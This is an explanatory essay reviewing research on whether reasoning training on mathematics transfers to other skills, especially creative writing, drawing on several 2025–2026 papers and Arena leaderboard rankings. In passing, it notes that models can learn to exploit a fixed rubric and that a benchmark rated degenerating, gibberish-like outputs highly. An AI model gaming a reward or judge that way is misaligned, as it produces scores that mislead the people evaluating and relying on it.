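In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that many had not improved at other things. To find out why, they trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's worked solutions. The other practised with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers.

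| Average score | Before training | After imitating solutions | After practising for a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Unlike practice, imitation seriously damaged the model's performance outside mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that practice mostly changed how readily the model used logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also changed its use of many words unrelated to the task.

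None of the four tests outside mathematics involved writing a story. Most of the average relative gain on them came from answering questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The score for following instructions rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. The researchers' transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics, was 29% for these four tests. It would be about 5% without the conversation test, where the base model had started very low.

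Skills don't always carry over between checkable subjects either. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), practice on code lowered mathematics scores, and practice on one kind of logic puzzle helped with mathematics but hurt coding.

### Separating the problems from the reward

Training on mathematics differs from training on conversation in both the problems and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on sets of 5,000 prompts, always with the same algorithm. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with the correct one, or from a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. The last column of the table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference model's on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday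 requests, after adjusting for length.

| Practice prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

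The results give each hypothesis some support. Training on mathematics with a verifier improved performance on everyday requests 45% as much as practice on conversation did. But some of this gain probably came from the base model learning to give a complete answer at all, and more practice of the same kind may not add much. A model that another team had trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers reached only 30.3%, while 1,000 conversation prompts were enough to reach 34.8%.

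Skill carried over much better from conversation to mathematics than the reverse. The model trained only on conversation did about as well on MATH500 as the one trained on mathematics, and scored slightly lower on the harder AIME problems (11.7% against 14.3%).

Training on mathematics could also undo earlier gains. After further training on mathematics with a verifier, the conversation model's score on everyday requests fell from 61.2% to 52.2%.

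The judge model might prefer the same responses as the reward model, so Yin and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge. The conversation model still scored higher than the mathematics model, 21.9% to 8.9%, but the scores were much lower than before, so the size of the difference clearly depends on the judge. The requests are also mostly for information and advice, not fiction.

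### Creative writing scores

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) tested four small models that other teams had trained mainly on mathematics and similar problems. The tests included a creative writing benchmark, which a judge model marks out of 100, and the researchers concluded that such models write poorly. That is fair when the four are compared with the researchers' own best models, which they trained on real users' requests with a reward model and which scored between 65.7 and 84.3.

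The mathematics models do better when compared with ordinary chat models. The standard chat versions of the two model families scored 49.8 and 55.0. The four mathematics models scored 40.1, 53.2, 60.0 and 68.4, and three of them beat the chat version from their own family. Two of those three learned by imitating a larger model, so some of their prose style may have come from that model.

The best evidence here that training on mathematics can improve creative writing, at least from a low starting point, is the model that scored 53.2. It learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone, and its base model had scored 39.1 at best. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the same base model directly on users' requests and reached 54.0, so on this benchmark training on mathematics did almost as well as training on open-ended requests. The mathematics model did much worse on WildBench, a test of everyday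 requests that runs from −100 to 100, scoring 4.9 against 22.2. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and they come from different teams.

### Better plans, but not clearly better prose

If reasoning practice helps writing, the benefit should be easiest to see in planning and consistency. Bhaskar and colleagues trained six pairs of models in which only one model reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the average score on everyday requests in all six pairs, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. It raised the creative writing score in five pairs, by 0.7 to 4.8 points, and lowered it in the sixth from 84.2 to 80.9. The best model had learned to list what the request required, group its ideas into themes and return to earlier parts of its plan. These habits would help a writer keep track of a plot, but not necessarily find an original metaphor.

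*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on both checkable problems and writing. The DeepSeek row compares two separate models.

| Model | WritingBench, without and with reasoning | AIME 2025, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2 and 71.8 | 20.9% and 67.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78.2 and 79.1 | 24.6% and 73.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and R1-0528 | 78.8 and 79.0 | 43.9% and 87.5% |

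With reasoning, the models' AIME scores were two to three times as high, but their writing scores barely changed. Liu and colleagues found that the models often checked an answer or abandoned an approach while reasoning about mathematics problems. On writing tasks, they mostly divided the work into parts and rarely went back to check anything.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on examples of drafting, criticising and revising, with a reward for useful corrections. Its WritingBench score rose from 71.8 to 83.8. So the model could learn to revise its writing, but its training on mathematics had not taught it to. WritingBench deserves some suspicion, because a model whose answers were turning into gibberish also scored very high on it. Liu and colleagues expect revision to fix faults that a judge can identify, such as repetition, factual errors and ignored instructions. They treat aesthetic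 judgments as separate, with no right answer.

Asking a model to reason also does little to improve its writing. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), ten models filled in missing parts of stories. Telling them to reason step by step raised the average quality score from 3.80 to 3.82, and telling them to consider what might have happened instead lowered it to 3.64.

There is less sign of a gain in originality. Thennal D K and Hatzel found that reasoning made one model family's stories more alike and another's less alike, with little meaningful difference overall. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's outputs become less varied in wording and meaning during RLVR. Those outputs were solutions to problems, so the same may not happen with fiction.

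Variety may even help with mathematics. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) describes a model that was first trained to write more varied text. After this model and the ordinary version were both trained on mathematics, the more varied model scored 4% higher on problems from American mathematics competitions.

Carryover may also depend on how closely the practice resembles writing. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) used the word game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that connects several words on the board, to train models. An 8-billion-parameter model got better on most measures of creativity, while two smaller ones improved mainly at mathematics and science. But the experiment did not separate the effect of wordplay from that of reinforcement learning in general, and a judge model supplied part of the reward.

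Reasoning can also make models worse at reading stories. *LitVISTA* (2026), which tests whether models can analyse the structure of literary narratives, found that reasoning helped GPT-5.1 but often hurt the performance of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper suggests that a narrow focus on cause and effect can distract a model from pacing, tension and figurative language.

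### What happened to released models

These experiments mostly used small models. The website Arena (2026) also covers the large models that companies have released. Its visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 22 November 2026, it had about 1.5 million votes on creative writing and ranked 425 models.

| Company | Older model | Newer model | Newest of the three |
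|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 61st | Gemini 3 Pro: 14th | Gemini 4 Argon: 2nd |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 74th | Claude Opus 4.5: 27th | Claude Opus 5.5: 3rd |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5: 71st | GPT-5: 163rd | GPT-5.2: 145th |

Google's and Anthropic's models became far better at mathematics and code over these generations, and voters came to prefer their writing too. The companies changed many things at once, so this doesn't show that one caused the other. But voters still prefer the writing of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a large model from February 2025 without reasoning training, to that of its later reasoning models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

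Two DeepSeek models offer a closer comparison. R1-0528 scored about twice as high as V3.1 on the AIME, but they rank 139th and 140th for creative writing. Turning on reasoning has mixed effects. Six of seven Claude models that Arena lists both with and without reasoning rank higher with it, while three of four DeepSeek models rank lower.

Writing is not simply a matter of general strength either. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first for creative writing but eighth in Arena's overall table.

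### Has the gap widened?

Motwani and colleagues write that the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as reinforcement learning has grown. They cite *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found that when a judge model scores several similar attempts, its scores for a single attempt can vary about as much as the scores of different attempts. Algorithms such as GRPO divide by the spread of the scores, so training amplifies this noise more as the attempts become more alike. This is a good reason to expect slow progress on open-ended tasks, but *ArenaRL* doesn't measure how the gap has changed between generations of models.

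Measuring the gap between models' skill in mathematics and in writing would require a common scale. The best models now score close to 100% on many mathematics tests. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scores 97.5% on MATH500 with reasoning. A gap measured with such a test could appear to shrink just because the mathematics score could hardly rise any further. Arena's ratings have no maximum, but they only compare models with one another.

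On Arena's scale, Claude Fable 5.2 is 41 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which is about a year older. This implies voters would prefer its writing about 56% of the time. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the same Claude model leads the second-placed one by 107 points, compared with 4 points for creative writing. These leads are weak evidence that models differ much more at coding, because Arena calculates the two rankings differently and careless votes shrink differences. Suppose careful readers would choose one model's stories 76% of the time, a 200-point lead. If half the voters chose at random, the measured lead would be only about 92 points.

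Writing scores also depend on who judges. Arena's voters are members of the public, whose taste can differ from that of trained readers. Judge models have their own biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training after text prediction made two small judge models more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the stories were presented. A writing score can therefore rise because the stories got longer.

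The claim that the gap has widened is plausible and fits the OpenAI and DeepSeek comparisons. But the Google and Anthropic rankings show that writing has improved too, and nobody has compared the two rates of progress on a scale that would settle the question.

### A missing check or different priorities?

Writing may also have lagged because companies worked less on it. At a meeting with developers, a questioner told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy". According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman agreed, said the company had put coding and reasoning first, and expected later versions to write better. His answer fits GPT-5.2's low rank on Arena, but it is also a convenient one for a company to give, since a problem of priorities sounds easier to fix than a missing reward.

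Yin and colleagues' results give some support to the priorities explanation. With the same algorithm and number of prompts, practice on open-ended requests produced large gains that had not levelled off at 5,000 prompts. But models can also learn to exploit a fixed rubric, and more effort alone would not fix that.

The two explanations also overlap, because the lack of a reliable check may itself shape companies' priorities. A company may prefer to spend money on code because a reliable check makes the results predictable. Companies are unlikely to be neglecting open-ended tasks for lack of users, since these tasks make up more than half of ChatGPT use, according to a study that Motwani and colleagues cite.

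An experiment could separate the explanations by giving writing and coding teams the same budget, increasing it in stages, and having expert readers judge the stories blind at each stage. If priorities are the main problem, the experts' ratings should keep rising with the budget. If the missing check is the main problem, their ratings should level off while the automatic scores keep rising.

Training models to write strict verse would be a cheaper test. A program can check much of a poem's metre and rhyme, but companies have little commercial reason to train models on either. If a modest amount of training made models excellent at metre but didn't improve their imagery, that would suggest that progress depends on having an automatic check. If the imagery improved just as quickly for the same effort, that would suggest that progress depends on what companies choose to work on. Companies could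 also publish their failed attempts to improve their models' fiction, because outsiders can't currently tell whether a company tried hard and failed or hardly tried.
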